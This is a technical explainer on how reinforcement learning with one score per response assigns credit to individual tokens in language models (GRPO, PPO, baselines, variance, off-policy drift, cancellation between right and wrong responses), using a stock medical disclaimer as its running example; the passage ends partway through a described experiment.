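# Which tokens get the credit when a language model is rewarded per response

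## How a language model is trained on one score per response

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, a grader scores the result, and an update makes the actions behind good scores more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, once a model can already write fluent text, to make its responses more helpful or more often correct. The score normally covers a whole response, but a response consists of hundreds or thousands of small choices of wording, and the training software has to turn the one score into an adjustment for each choice. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The most common method gives every choice in a response the same credit.

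When every token in a response gets the same credit, training may reinforce phrases that did nothing to make the response good. A hedge, a disclaimer or a stock phrase in a good response gets as much credit as the sentence that answered the question. This is one of several possible explanations for chatbots' formulaic writing.

### Tokens, policy and sampling

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain more than 100,000. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this until it draws a special token that ends the response. This process is called sampling, and it is why the same prompt can produce different responses.

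In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible next actions, which here are tokens. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine these probabilities, so that certain tokens become more or less likely in certain contexts. A verbal habit is a run of tokens that has a high probability in many different contexts.

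### Where the score comes from

The score is called the reward, and whatever produces it is called the grader. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on this kind of training, distinguishes training against a learned judge from training against a program.

Learning from human preferences uses the learned judge. People compare responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, so that it can score far more responses than people could read. It takes in a prompt with a complete response and outputs one number, $r$. Training fits these numbers so that the probability of people preferring response A to response B is

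$$\sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are predicted to be equally likely to be preferred, and a response that leads by 2 has a predicted probability of about 88 percent. Later systems followed the training steps OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022. OpenAI trained the model to imitate human demonstrations, trained a reward model on human comparisons of responses, and then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to get higher scores from the reward model. People ranked four to nine responses per prompt, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In some later set-ups, a language model with written grading instructions judges the responses.

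In learning from checkable answers, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a programming task with tests, a program scores each response 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The choice of grader matters a good deal for stock phrases, because a reward model trained on human preferences may score a response higher for a polite disclaimer, whereas a program that checks only the final answer cannot.

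Both kinds of grader normally give a response-level reward, a single score for the whole response. A checker's score is also an outcome reward because it depends only on the final result, whereas a process reward scores intermediate steps.

### One training step

Suppose a prompt asks for the most paracetamol a healthy adult may take in 24 hours, and the reference answer is 4 grams. The software samples four responses from the current policy, and a checker compares the dose in each with the reference. Two responses give 4 grams and receive a reward of 1, while the other two give a different dose and receive 0.

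If the model always answered this question correctly, a reward of 1 would be expected, and there would be nothing to learn from it. The software therefore subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, from each reward. The difference, called the advantage, measures how much better the response did than expected. With the group's average reward of 0.5 as the baseline, the right responses have an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5.

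The update then changes the weights $\theta$ in proportion to

$$A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

summed over the tokens, an expression that follows from applying calculus to the expected reward. Here $a_t$ is the token at position $t$, $s_t$ is the prompt together with all earlier tokens, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to that token. The gradient term is the direction in which the weights must move to make the token likelier. A positive advantage $A_t$ moves them that way, a negative one moves them the opposite way, and an advantage of zero contributes nothing. Afterwards the model samples fresh responses to other prompts and the cycle starts again, often for thousands of batches. Many set-ups add a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model, although developers who train on checkable answers often switch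 it off.

### PPO and GRPO

The main methods differ in how they estimate the advantage. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, which developers normally use with a learned value function when they train language models. The value function is a second network that estimates the remaining reward at each point in a partly written response. In the simplest version, where the only reward arrives at the end, a token's advantage is the change in that estimate. If the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.9 when the model writes the dose, the dose has an advantage of 0.4. A disclaimer that barely changes the estimate has an advantage of about zero.

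PPO also discourages large updates. It computes the ratio of a token's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones. Once that ratio has moved far enough from 1 in the intended direction, the token stops contributing to the update.

All this depends on a good value function, which is hard to learn and expensive to keep. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on training models to explain decisions in mobile networks, notes that the value network is about as large as the policy itself. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in 2024, keeps PPO's restrained update and drops the value function. It samples a group of $G$ responses to one prompt and compares them with each other:

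$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token of response $i$ receives the same $A_i$. That is uniform credit.

For the four paracetamol responses the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5, and since each reward lies 0.5 away from it, the standard deviation is also 0.5. The right responses get (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and the wrong ones (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. If a right response has 60 tokens, then all 60 carry +1, from the figure "4" to the last full stop. (Software that computes the standard deviation with $G - 1$ in the denominator gets ±0.87, which changes only the scale.)

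*Token Hidden Reward* (2025) explains that with right-or-wrong rewards, the advantages depend only on the fraction $q$ of right responses in the group. A right response gets $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ and a wrong one gets $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. If only one of the four had been right, it would have received +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. The rarer right responses are in a group, the larger the advantage each one gets. A group whose responses all earn the same reward produces no update, because there are no differences to learn from.

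### The credit assignment problem

In 1961, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, described the problem of dividing credit for a success among the decisions that led to it. A chess program receives the result of the game, but a win follows from a vast number of internal decisions. If there were a million decisions, each could get a millionth of the credit. Minsky thought this worked only in machines whose parts were largely independent of one another, and that such machines were correspondingly weak at solving problems.

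Minsky's cautionary example was Friedberg's program-writing program, which generated random programs of 64 instructions, ran them, and after each success strengthened the individual instructions at their fixed positions. It learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky thought this was because it rewarded instructions one by one, when credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do something together.

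GRPO's uniform credit closely resembles the equal shares that Minsky doubted, yet it trains very capable models. The two cases differ in that a language model already writes competent text when this training starts, and each update to a token applies in the context of everything before it. Zhang's (2026) survey of credit assignment for language models, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, calls uniform credit a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter responses.

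A single score gives less information per token as responses get longer, because a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit however long the response is. By Zhang's figures, an easy mathematics problem takes about 500 tokens, and hard competition problems take from 10,000 to more than 30,000. Agents, models that work through a task by calling tools and reading the results, routinely use between 100,000 and 500,000 tokens. In one software-engineering set-up, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If such a run fails because of a wrong tool call at the third turn, dozens of sound actions after it receive the same penalty. Agent training often works this way. In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026), for example, the GRPO baseline gives the same advantage to every token the model generated in a run, including reasoning and tool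 calls.

### What "token-level" and "sequence-level" can describe

Papers on the subject use these two words for four separate quantities, and a method can be token-level in one and sequence-level in another.

- Reward: the grader scores the whole response once, or scores its tokens separately.
- Advantage: all tokens of a response share one value, as in GRPO, or each has its own, as in PPO.
- Averaging of the loss (the quantity that training minimises): the software averages within each response before averaging across responses, or pools all tokens with equal weight.
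- Probability ratio: the update compares new and old probabilities token by token, or once for the whole response.

A "token-level" loss, standard in several widely used training libraries, is averaged over tokens, which changes how much long responses count relative to short ones. *PrAg-PO* (2026) describes this loss as bringing fairer credit assignment, but in the paper's formula every token of a response still has the same advantage, the group-normalised reward. A disclaimer therefore gets the same advantage as the answer it follows.

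### Common practice in 2026

Developers now combine these techniques in long sequences. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, lists three basic methods, which are imitating good examples, learning from human preferences, and learning from checkable answers. Lambert cites SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training, which is mostly reinforcement learning, grew from 5 percent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55 percent in late 2026. Pretraining, the initial stage of learning from large amounts of text, fell from 67 to 7 percent. *CRAFT* describes GRPO as the de facto choice for training on reasoning tasks.

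In 2026, several laboratories adopted a recipe that first trains a set of specialist models and then merges them into one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on one such family of models, describes the recipe in unusual detail. DeepSeek trained each specialist with GRPO. Rule-based checkers and tests graded the tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model, which learns to output a single number, with the model itself, which judged responses against written rubrics. More than ten specialists then taught one final model, the student, through on-policy distillation. The student writes its own responses, and at each token training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's.

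Distillation gives the final model a separate signal for every token, but it probably doesn't solve the credit problem, because the teachers learned from scores for whole responses. If GRPO left a specialist with a needless stock phrase, the student would presumably learn it too, since it is trained to match what the teacher would have written.

### A correct answer with a stock disclaimer

Suppose one of the two correct paracetamol responses ends by saying that the model is not a doctor and that a healthcare professional should confirm the dose. The checker looked only at the figure of 4 grams, but GRPO still gives every token in that closing sentence an advantage of +1. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on models that answer questions about images, raises the same concern that a rewarded response can contain generic templates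 and formatting phrases, which a shared advantage reinforces as much as the tokens that answer the question. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) likewise argues that the updates at different positions are not all equally useful, even though the tokens share an advantage.

Disclaimers of this sort are common. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* asked ten chatbots about low back pain and found disclaimers in 207 of 250 answers to text questions but only 14 of 50 answers to questions with images, so their frequency depends on the kind of prompt. These counts don't show where the disclaimers came from. A model may have learned them from demonstrations before any reinforcement learning, or from a grader that scores cautious answers higher. They may also be useful, since *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns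 for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* regards explicit disclaimers as crucial because wrong medical advice can do serious harm.

An unearned habit is a recurring wording that training made more common even though it does not make responses better. The +1 is not enough to tell whether coarse credit produces such habits, because it comes from a single response. If the two wrong answers end with the same disclaimer, its tokens receive −1 in those answers.

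## What uniform credit does to each token on average

Whether training makes a disclaimer more common depends on the average update over all the responses the model might write, including those without it. This average is easy to calculate, and it contradicts the most obvious argument for the claim that coarse credit spreads stock phrases.

### The simple argument

The argument goes like this:

1. Every token of a rewarded response gets the same credit.
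2. Credit makes tokens more probable.
3. Stock phrases occur in many rewarded responses.
4. Therefore training makes stock phrases more probable.

GRPO gives every token in a response equal credit, and Lambert describes the same practice for other methods without a value function in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the textbook on human feedback. Stock phrases almost certainly occur in many rewarded responses. But credit doesn't necessarily make a token more probable on average. A positive advantage raises the probability of the token the model wrote, but at the same point in other responses the model writes other tokens, which also get credit, and the probabilities of all the candidates must add up to 1.

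Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, isolate the problem with a case in which the grader gives every response a reward of 1 and the software subtracts no baseline. Every token the model writes gets credit, yet the expected update is zero. Common tokens get credit more often than rare ones, but each push is smaller because they are already probable, and the two effects cancel exactly.

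### The gradient of a response-level reward

The cancellation follows from the formula that training software uses. Let $y = (a_1, \dots, a_T)$ be a response to a prompt $x$, and let $R(y)$ be its reward. Training tries to raise the expected reward, the average over all possible responses weighted by their probabilities:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)$$

The weights $\theta$ affect the probabilities but not the grader, so the gradient of $J$ is the sum of $R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Nobody can compute that sum over every possible text. The identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$ turns it into an average, which sampled responses can estimate:

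$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Write $g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the gradient of the token at position $t$, where $s_t$ is again the prompt plus the earlier tokens. Then

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(y)\, g_t \right]$$

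The same reward multiplies every token's gradient. Uniform credit is therefore not a shortcut that GRPO's designers took at the expense of accuracy. It is what calculus gives for a reward that covers the whole response, and the basic algorithm built on it, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. (Statisticians call $g_t$ the "score", which explains Marek and Ryabinin's title. It has nothing to do with the grader's score.)

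Now hold the earlier text $s$ fixed and average the gradient over every token $v$ that the model might write next:

$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v \mid s) = \sum_v \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(v \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The average is zero because the probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights. If every candidate token would lead to the same reward, that reward is a constant that multiplies a sum equal to zero. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, this means you can add or subtract any term that doesn't depend on the current token from the reward without changing the expected update. Subtracting a baseline relies on the same fact.

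### Why exact token-level credit gives the same average

Let $V(s_t)$ be the expected reward before the model writes the token at position $t$, and $Q(s_t, a_t)$ the expected reward just after. The token's real contribution is the difference, $A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$, called its exact advantage.

Under uniform credit the token gets $R$, which also depends on everything the model writes later. Averaging over those later tokens turns $R$ into $Q(s_t, a_t)$. Subtracting $V(s_t)$ then changes nothing, since $V(s_t)$ was settled before the model chose the token. So

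$$\mathbb{E}[R\, g_t \mid s_t] = \mathbb{E}[Q(s_t, a_t)\, g_t \mid s_t] = \mathbb{E}[A(s_t, a_t)\, g_t \mid s_t]$$

Uniform credit and perfect token-level credit produce the same update on average. If the choice of token doesn't affect the expected reward, given the text before it, the token's exact advantage is zero, and so is its expected contribution to the update under either method. Lambert lists several quantities that can multiply a token's gradient, from the total reward to the exact advantage, all of which give the same expected gradient.

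Uniform credit can be right on average even though it credits a disclaimer with the whole reward. The exact advantages in a response add up to the reward minus the expected reward at the start. In the paracetamol example, a right dose might raise the expected reward from 0.5 to 1 while the remaining tokens add nothing, for a total of 0.5. Uniform credit gives every token that total, so each one gets its own contribution plus the contributions of all the others. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) calls this surplus "aliased credit". If the contributions are exact advantages, the surplus averages out, because the earlier contributions were fixed before the model chose the current token and so act as a constant, and the later ones average to zero whichever token it chose.

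The result holds only if the current policy wrote the responses and the average covers all possible responses, not just a handful of samples.

### A disclaimer after right and wrong answers

Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time. It adds a disclaimer after 80 percent of its right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones, so 60 percent of all responses contain one. The grader checks only the answer.

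For simplicity, we treat the disclaimer as a single token whose only alternative is the token that ends the response. We give the model two adjustable numbers, the log-odds of a disclaimer after a right answer and the log-odds after a wrong one. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log(p/(1-p))$, which rise as $p$ rises. The gradient is $1 - p$ when the model adds the disclaimer and $-p$ when it doesn't. The push on the disclaimer is this gradient times the advantage. With a baseline of 0.5, the advantage is +0.5 for a right answer and −0.5 for a wrong one.

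After right answers the expected push is

$$0.8 \times (0.5 \times 0.2) + 0.2 \times (0.5 \times -0.8) = 0.08 - 0.08 = 0$$

and after wrong answers it is

$$0.4 \times (-0.5 \times 0.6) + 0.6 \times (-0.5 \times -0.4) = -0.12 + 0.12 = 0$$

The simple argument fails because it considers only the responses that contain a disclaimer. Two thirds of those are right, so the average advantage of a disclaimer token is about +0.17, which seems to make disclaimers more likely. But a right answer that stops without a disclaimer also gets +0.5, and this makes disclaimers less likely. These responses are rarer, but each one has four times as much effect as a response with a disclaimer.

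Thinking of the update as imitation leads to the same conclusion. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, each update amounts to supervised training on the right responses, a connection that Marek and Ryabinin also draw. The model already adds a disclaimer after 80 percent of its right answers, so 80 percent of the responses it trains on have one, and on average the training doesn't change that rate.

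The phrase "given the text before it" matters here. Suppose the model puts the disclaimer at the start, with the same overall frequencies. Sixty percent of responses open with one, and two thirds of those are right, compared with one quarter of the rest. The disclaimer now comes before the answer, and the chance of a right answer depends on it. Its expected push is $0.6 \times 0.4 \times (2/3 - 1/4) = +0.1$. Perfect token-level credit would give it the same push, because opening with a disclaimer does lead to more right answers from this model.

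### What happens in a group of four

Real updates use a few samples. In the earlier example of the disclaimer at the end, the software might sample two right responses, both with the disclaimer, and two wrong ones, only one of which has it.

Each right answer pushes the disclaimer up by $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. Averaged over the four responses, that is $0.2 / 4 = +0.05$ for disclaimers after right answers. Of the wrong answers, the one with a disclaimer contributes $-0.5 \times 0.6 = -0.3$, and the one without contributes $-0.5 \times -0.4 = +0.2$. Their sum over four is −0.025. In this group the model learns to add more disclaimers after right answers and fewer after wrong ones, although the disclaimer made no difference to any reward. (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of 0.5, which doubles both numbers.)

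This is luck, and other groups push the other way. For groups with two right and two wrong answers, the possibilities are as follows.

| Answers of that kind with a disclaimer | Chance among the two right answers | Push after right answers | Chance among the two wrong answers | Push after wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 64% | +0.05 | 16% | −0.15 |
| One | 32% | −0.075 | 48% | −0.025 |
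| Neither | 4% | −0.20 | 36% | +0.10 |

The pushes in each column average to zero when weighted by their probabilities. But after right answers, almost two thirds of these groups push the disclaimer up slightly and the rest push it down harder, so someone who inspected a few updates could easily conclude that training favours the disclaimer.

### The cost of coarse credit is variance

The disclaimer's advantage is zero in every response, so exact token-level advantages would give it zero push in every group. Uniform credit gives it zero push only on average. This adds variance, so the update from a limited sample scatters around the correct average.

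The scatter grows with the length of the response. Each token's gradient averages to zero whatever came before it, so the gradients of different tokens are uncorrelated and their variances add up. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, compare the process to a random walk, which strays further from its starting point the longer it goes on. The final reward then multiplies the whole sum.

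By Zhang's figures, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, averaged about 23,000 tokens per problem on a 2025 mathematics competition, about 46 times as many as an easy problem takes. If all tokens were equally noisy, the variance would grow by the same factor, and training would need 46 times as many responses to estimate one token's effect equally well. The noise is largest relative to the signal for the tokens that matter least. The paper on outcome-grounded advantages argues that this makes it hard for the policy to distinguish important reasoning steps from filler.

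Tokens are not in fact equally noisy. Li and colleagues approximate the squared size of a token's gradient from the model's probabilities alone:

$$1 - 2\pi(a_t) + \sum_v \pi(v)^2$$

Suppose the model has two possible next tokens. The squared length of the gradient of the written token's log-probability, taken with respect to the logits, is 0.5 if the two were equally likely and 0.0002 if the written token had a 99 percent probability. Most tokens in a stock phrase are predictable. Once a model has written "I am not a", the next word is close to certain, so its gradient is tiny. The noise that affects a stock phrase therefore falls mainly on the token where the model either starts the phrase or writes something else.

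Subtracting a baseline reduces the variance. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, expresses the variance for a single token as the average squared size of the gradient times the variance of the reward around the baseline. This assumes that the size of the gradient is unrelated to the reward. If a model is right half the time and there is no baseline, the reward multiplies each gradient by 1 or 0, and the average square of that multiplier is 0.5. A baseline of 0.5 reduces it to 0.25. For a model that is right 90 percent of the time, a baseline of 0.9 reduces it from 0.9 to 0.09.

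GRPO estimates the baseline from the group's average reward, which includes the response being scored, so it breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the token. Marek and Ryabinin note that this only scales the expected gradient by $1 - 1/G$, or three quarters for a group of four, without changing its direction. Lambert describes a variant, REINFORCE Leave One Out, that averages only the other responses in the group and is unbiased.

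A single baseline for the whole prompt can't completely remove the noise in the disclaimer's credit. The disclaimer comes after the answer, when the reward is already settled, but the baseline is still 0.5, so the disclaimer gets +0.5 or −0.5 for an answer it can't affect. A baseline updated as the response is written would be 1 after a right answer and 0 after a wrong one, so the disclaimer would get zero credit in every response. PPO's value function is meant to learn such a baseline.

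Li and colleagues try a method that takes less compute. They calculate a separate baseline for each position from the group's rewards, giving more weight to responses whose gradients have been large up to that point. With four responses per prompt, their method performed as well as training with groups of 32 and used over 65 percent fewer tokens. They also found that with ordinary group baselines, training could run well for hundreds of steps and then collapse after a sudden surge in the gradient. Variance can therefore waste tokens and destabilise training, even though it does not favour any particular phrase on average.

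### A phrase can spread without any push

The disclaimer can still become much more common. Suppose training raises the model's accuracy from 50 to 90 percent and leaves its behaviour after each kind of answer alone. It still adds a disclaimer after 80 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones. The share of responses with a disclaimer was

$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 60\%$$

and is now

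$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 76\%$$

Nothing has reinforced the disclaimer. The model writes more responses of the kind that usually end with one.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the general rule. Let $\omega$ be the factor by which an update multiplies a response's probability, and let $s$ measure some trait of the response, here 1 if it has a disclaimer and 0 otherwise. The average level of the trait then changes by

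$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

the covariance between the two. A trait becomes more common if the responses that have it gain probability. This is the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait. (The full equation has a second term for traits whose measurement itself changes during training. For a trait that anyone can read off the text, that term is zero.)

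In the example, training multiplies the probability of right responses by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 and the probability of wrong ones by 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The average of $\omega s$ is $0.5 \times 1.8 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.76$. Subtracting the old rate of 0.60 gives a covariance of 0.16, which equals the rise of 16 percentage points.

Soubki and colleagues first tested the rule on a toy policy small enough for exact calculation, with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. They gave some responses a trait that correlated with quality but did not itself affect the reward, then trained the policy with GRPO. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. Likewise, if the model had added the disclaimer after 40 percent of right answers and 80 percent of wrong ones, the same gain in accuracy would have reduced the disclaimer's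 overall rate from 60 to 44 percent.

This kind of spread would happen even without coarse credit. If perfect token-level credit rewarded only the answer, accuracy would still rise and the disclaimer would still go from 60 to 76 percent. Even a model that was always right would add the disclaimer only 80 percent of the time, so a higher rate would need another explanation. Distinguishing this effect from other causes requires comparing the disclaimer's rate before and after training separately for right and wrong answers, since the overall rate combines them.

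### Where real training departs from the derivation

Real training violates the assumptions in several ways. Most obviously, the sample is finite, so chance pushes like those in the group of four don't always cancel, even over a long run.

The example gave the model separate numbers for disclaimers after right and wrong answers, but a real network uses the same weights to write the dose, the disclaimer and everything else. The disclaimer's own tokens still contribute nothing to the expected update, but updates from other tokens can change how likely the disclaimer is. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of all tokens moved in the opposite direction to their response's advantage in a GRPO step, partly because tokens in a batch influence one another. Clipping can also stop a token's contributions from averaging to zero,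 since whether the token still counts towards the update depends on how far its own probability has moved.

Normalisation takes two forms, with different effects. Dividing by the group's standard deviation leaves the disclaimer's expected push at zero, because the divisor depends only on the rewards, which the disclaimer doesn't affect. For right-or-wrong rewards, the division only changes how much each prompt counts. Lambert points out that it gives extra weight to prompts the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

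Dividing by length is not harmless. Standard GRPO averages the loss within each response, so a token in a short response counts for more. Suppose an answer takes 40 tokens and the disclaimer adds 20. The choice to add it then has a weight of 1/60, and the choice to stop has a weight of 1/40. After right answers the expected push on the disclaimer becomes

$$0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{60} - \tfrac{1}{40}\right) \approx -0.0007$$

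and after wrong answers it is +0.001. The chance push from a single response is about five times as large, but chance pushes tend to average out and this one doesn't. It makes the model briefer when it is right and wordier when it is wrong, although the disclaimer never affects the reward.

Pooling all tokens with equal weight removes this bias. *EviRover* (2026), a paper on training agents for perception tasks, objects that pooling lets long responses dominate the update, which undoes GRPO's balance of positive and negative advantages whenever length correlates with reward. But the exact gradient is also a sum over tokens, so longer responses contribute more terms to it too. The objection is a good reason to worry about noise and stability, but not to think that pooling pushes neutral phrases in a particular direction.

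The remaining assumption is that the current policy generated the responses, which is seldom exactly true. Developers often take several update steps on one batch, so the later steps use responses from a slightly older policy. In asynchronous training, some processors generate responses while others update the weights, so the responses come from older weights. Even with identical weights, the software for generating responses and the software for computing gradients can give slightly different probabilities.

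The exact correction would multiply each response by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that wrote it. That ratio is a product over all tokens and varies greatly, so most software corrects token by token. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, show that this works as a first-order approximation, which replaces the product of the token ratios with 1 plus the sum of their changes. The approximation is good only while the two policies stay close. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 0.1 percent more probable, the product is 2.72 but the approximation gives 2. If each has become 0.01 percent more probable, the product is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.1.

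Without an adequate correction, a neutral token does get a push. Marek and Ryabinin split the expected update at a given point in the text into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\, g_t] = \mathbb{E}_q[R]\; \mathbb{E}_q[g_t] + \text{Cov}_q(R, g_t)$$

Here $q$ is the policy that generated the responses. The covariance is the useful signal, because it depends on which token led to which reward. The other part, called drift, disappears when $q$ is the current policy, since the average gradient is then zero. Otherwise, drift acts on tokens whether or not they affect the reward.

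In the disclaimer example, suppose the older policy added disclaimers after 80 percent of right answers and the current one adds them after 75 percent. The expected push is the advantage times the difference between the two rates, $0.5 \times (0.80 - 0.75) = +0.025$, which moves the model back towards the older rate. If the rate after wrong answers has risen from 40 percent to 45 percent, the push is $-0.5 \times (0.40 - 0.45) = +0.025$, which moves the model further from the older rate. Subtracting the group's average reward doesn't prevent this drift, because the expected advantage is still positive once the model has written a right answer and negative once it has written a wrong one. Marek and Ryabinin's remedy, score centering, removes the drift at every point in the text by subtracting the average gradient under the older policy from each token's gradient.

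Drift can ruin a training run. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) trained a small model for 40 steps on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Its accuracy rose from 8.2 percent to 46.5 percent with fresh samples. With uncorrected updates, it reached only 26.4 percent when a lower-precision copy wrote the responses, and fell to 0.2 percent when the copy writing the responses kept its initial weights throughout. The experiment used severe conditions to make the problem visible within a short run, and it measured accuracy, not wording. Milder mismatches can be tolerable. When Marek and Ryabinin trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with responses written at only slightly reduced precision, uncorrected training stayed stable for 800 steps and did about as well as the corrected versions.

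## How comparing good and bad responses separates tokens

Cheng and colleagues found that in a GRPO step, the probabilities of nearly half of all tokens move against the sign of their response's advantage, partly because tokens in a batch influence one another. They think this interaction separates useful tokens from the rest, since right and wrong responses share many tokens. According to their cancellation hypothesis, the credit a shared token gets in good responses cancels the blame it gets in bad ones, while tokens particular to good responses keep most of their reinforcement.

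Researchers computed every token's log-probability just before and just after a single GRPO step. Log-probabilities rose and fell in almost the same proportions in right and wrong responses, and by similar amounts. When the researchers left the wrong responses out of the update, far fewer tokens moved in the direction opposite to their advantage, so most of these reversals must come from right and wrong responses affecting each other's tokens.

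### How one token's update moves another

Let $g_j$ be the gradient of token $j$'s log-probability, $A_j$ the advantage it gets from its response, $N$ the number of tokens in the batch and $\eta$ the size of the step. For a small step, the change in the token's log-probability is

$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\Big( A_j \lVert g_j \rVert^2 + \sum_{k \neq j} A_k \langle g_j, g_k \rangle \Big)$$

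The first part, the token's own term, always has the same sign as its advantage. The second part, the coupling term, adds up the effects of all the other tokens. The inner product $\langle g_j, g_k \rangle$ is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, in which case a gradient step that raises or lowers the probability of token $k$ does the same to token $j$. A token in a right answer can therefore lose probability if enough tokens with similar gradients appear in wrong answers.

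Inner products over all of a model's weights are expensive to compute, so Cheng and colleagues approximated them with the last layer alone, which turns the network's internal state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. There the inner product is the similarity of the two internal states times a factor that depends only on the predicted probabilities. If the model wrote the same token $o$ in both places, that factor is

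$$(1 - \pi_j(o))(1 - \pi_k(o))$$

If "However" has a probability of 20 percent in both places, the factor is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If it has a probability of 99 percent in both, the factor is 0.0001. For two different tokens, the factor is usually close to zero because neither is likely where the model wrote the other. Strong coupling therefore requires the same token, a similar context and low confidence. In a stock phrase, the model usually has low confidence only in the opening words.

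To test this, the researchers removed selected tokens from an update and compared the result with the full update. Removing random tokens lowered the probability of the token they were watching about half the time, as expected by chance. Removing identical tokens that the model had predicted with low confidence lowered it 75 percent of the time. Removing tokens that met only one of these two conditions lowered it 66 percent of the time in one case and 43 percent in the other. The last-layer approximation gets the direction of change right for about 70 percent of tokens, which is good enough to find the general pattern but not to predict the change for a particular token.

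### What survives the comparison

The advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero. Let $m_{i,u}$ measure how strongly the gradient of response $i$ points in some direction $u$, such as the direction that makes a disclaimer likelier. The group's total push in that direction is

$$S_u = \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, m_{i,u} = \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,(m_{i,u} - \bar{m}_u)$$

where $\bar{m}_u$ is the group's average. Subtracting the average changes nothing because the advantages sum to zero. Divided by $G$, the expression is the covariance between the advantage and the strength of that direction. Take the four paracetamol responses, with advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four push equally towards writing "grams" instead of "g", the total is zero. If both right answers and only one wrong answer do, the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = +1, and the push survives.

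Cancellation also makes the update less noisy. Suppose the gradient of each of the four responses has squared length $n$ and each pair of gradients has dot product $c$. If the gradients didn't overlap, the combined update would have squared length $4n$. When they do, the part that all four share cancels, and the squared length is $4n - 4c$ because the products of advantages from different responses sum to −4.

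A phrase can be more common in good responses without gaining, because $m_{i,u}$ comes from the gradient, which takes into account how likely the phrase was. In the earlier example, a closing disclaimer is twice as common after right answers, but its gradient does not covary with the advantage, while the gradient of an opening disclaimer does. Cancellation can therefore separate phrases that predict success from those that only follow it, although it does so unreliably in a group of four or eight responses.

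### Training on successes alone

If cancellation between good and bad responses separates the tokens, removing the bad responses should disrupt that separation. Cheng and colleagues tested this by making two separate updates from the same saved copy of the model, using the same batch of responses. One was ordinary GRPO, and the other set the advantage of every wrong response to zero. They then measured the changes on all the original responses and grouped the tokens by part of speech, using an automatic tagger.

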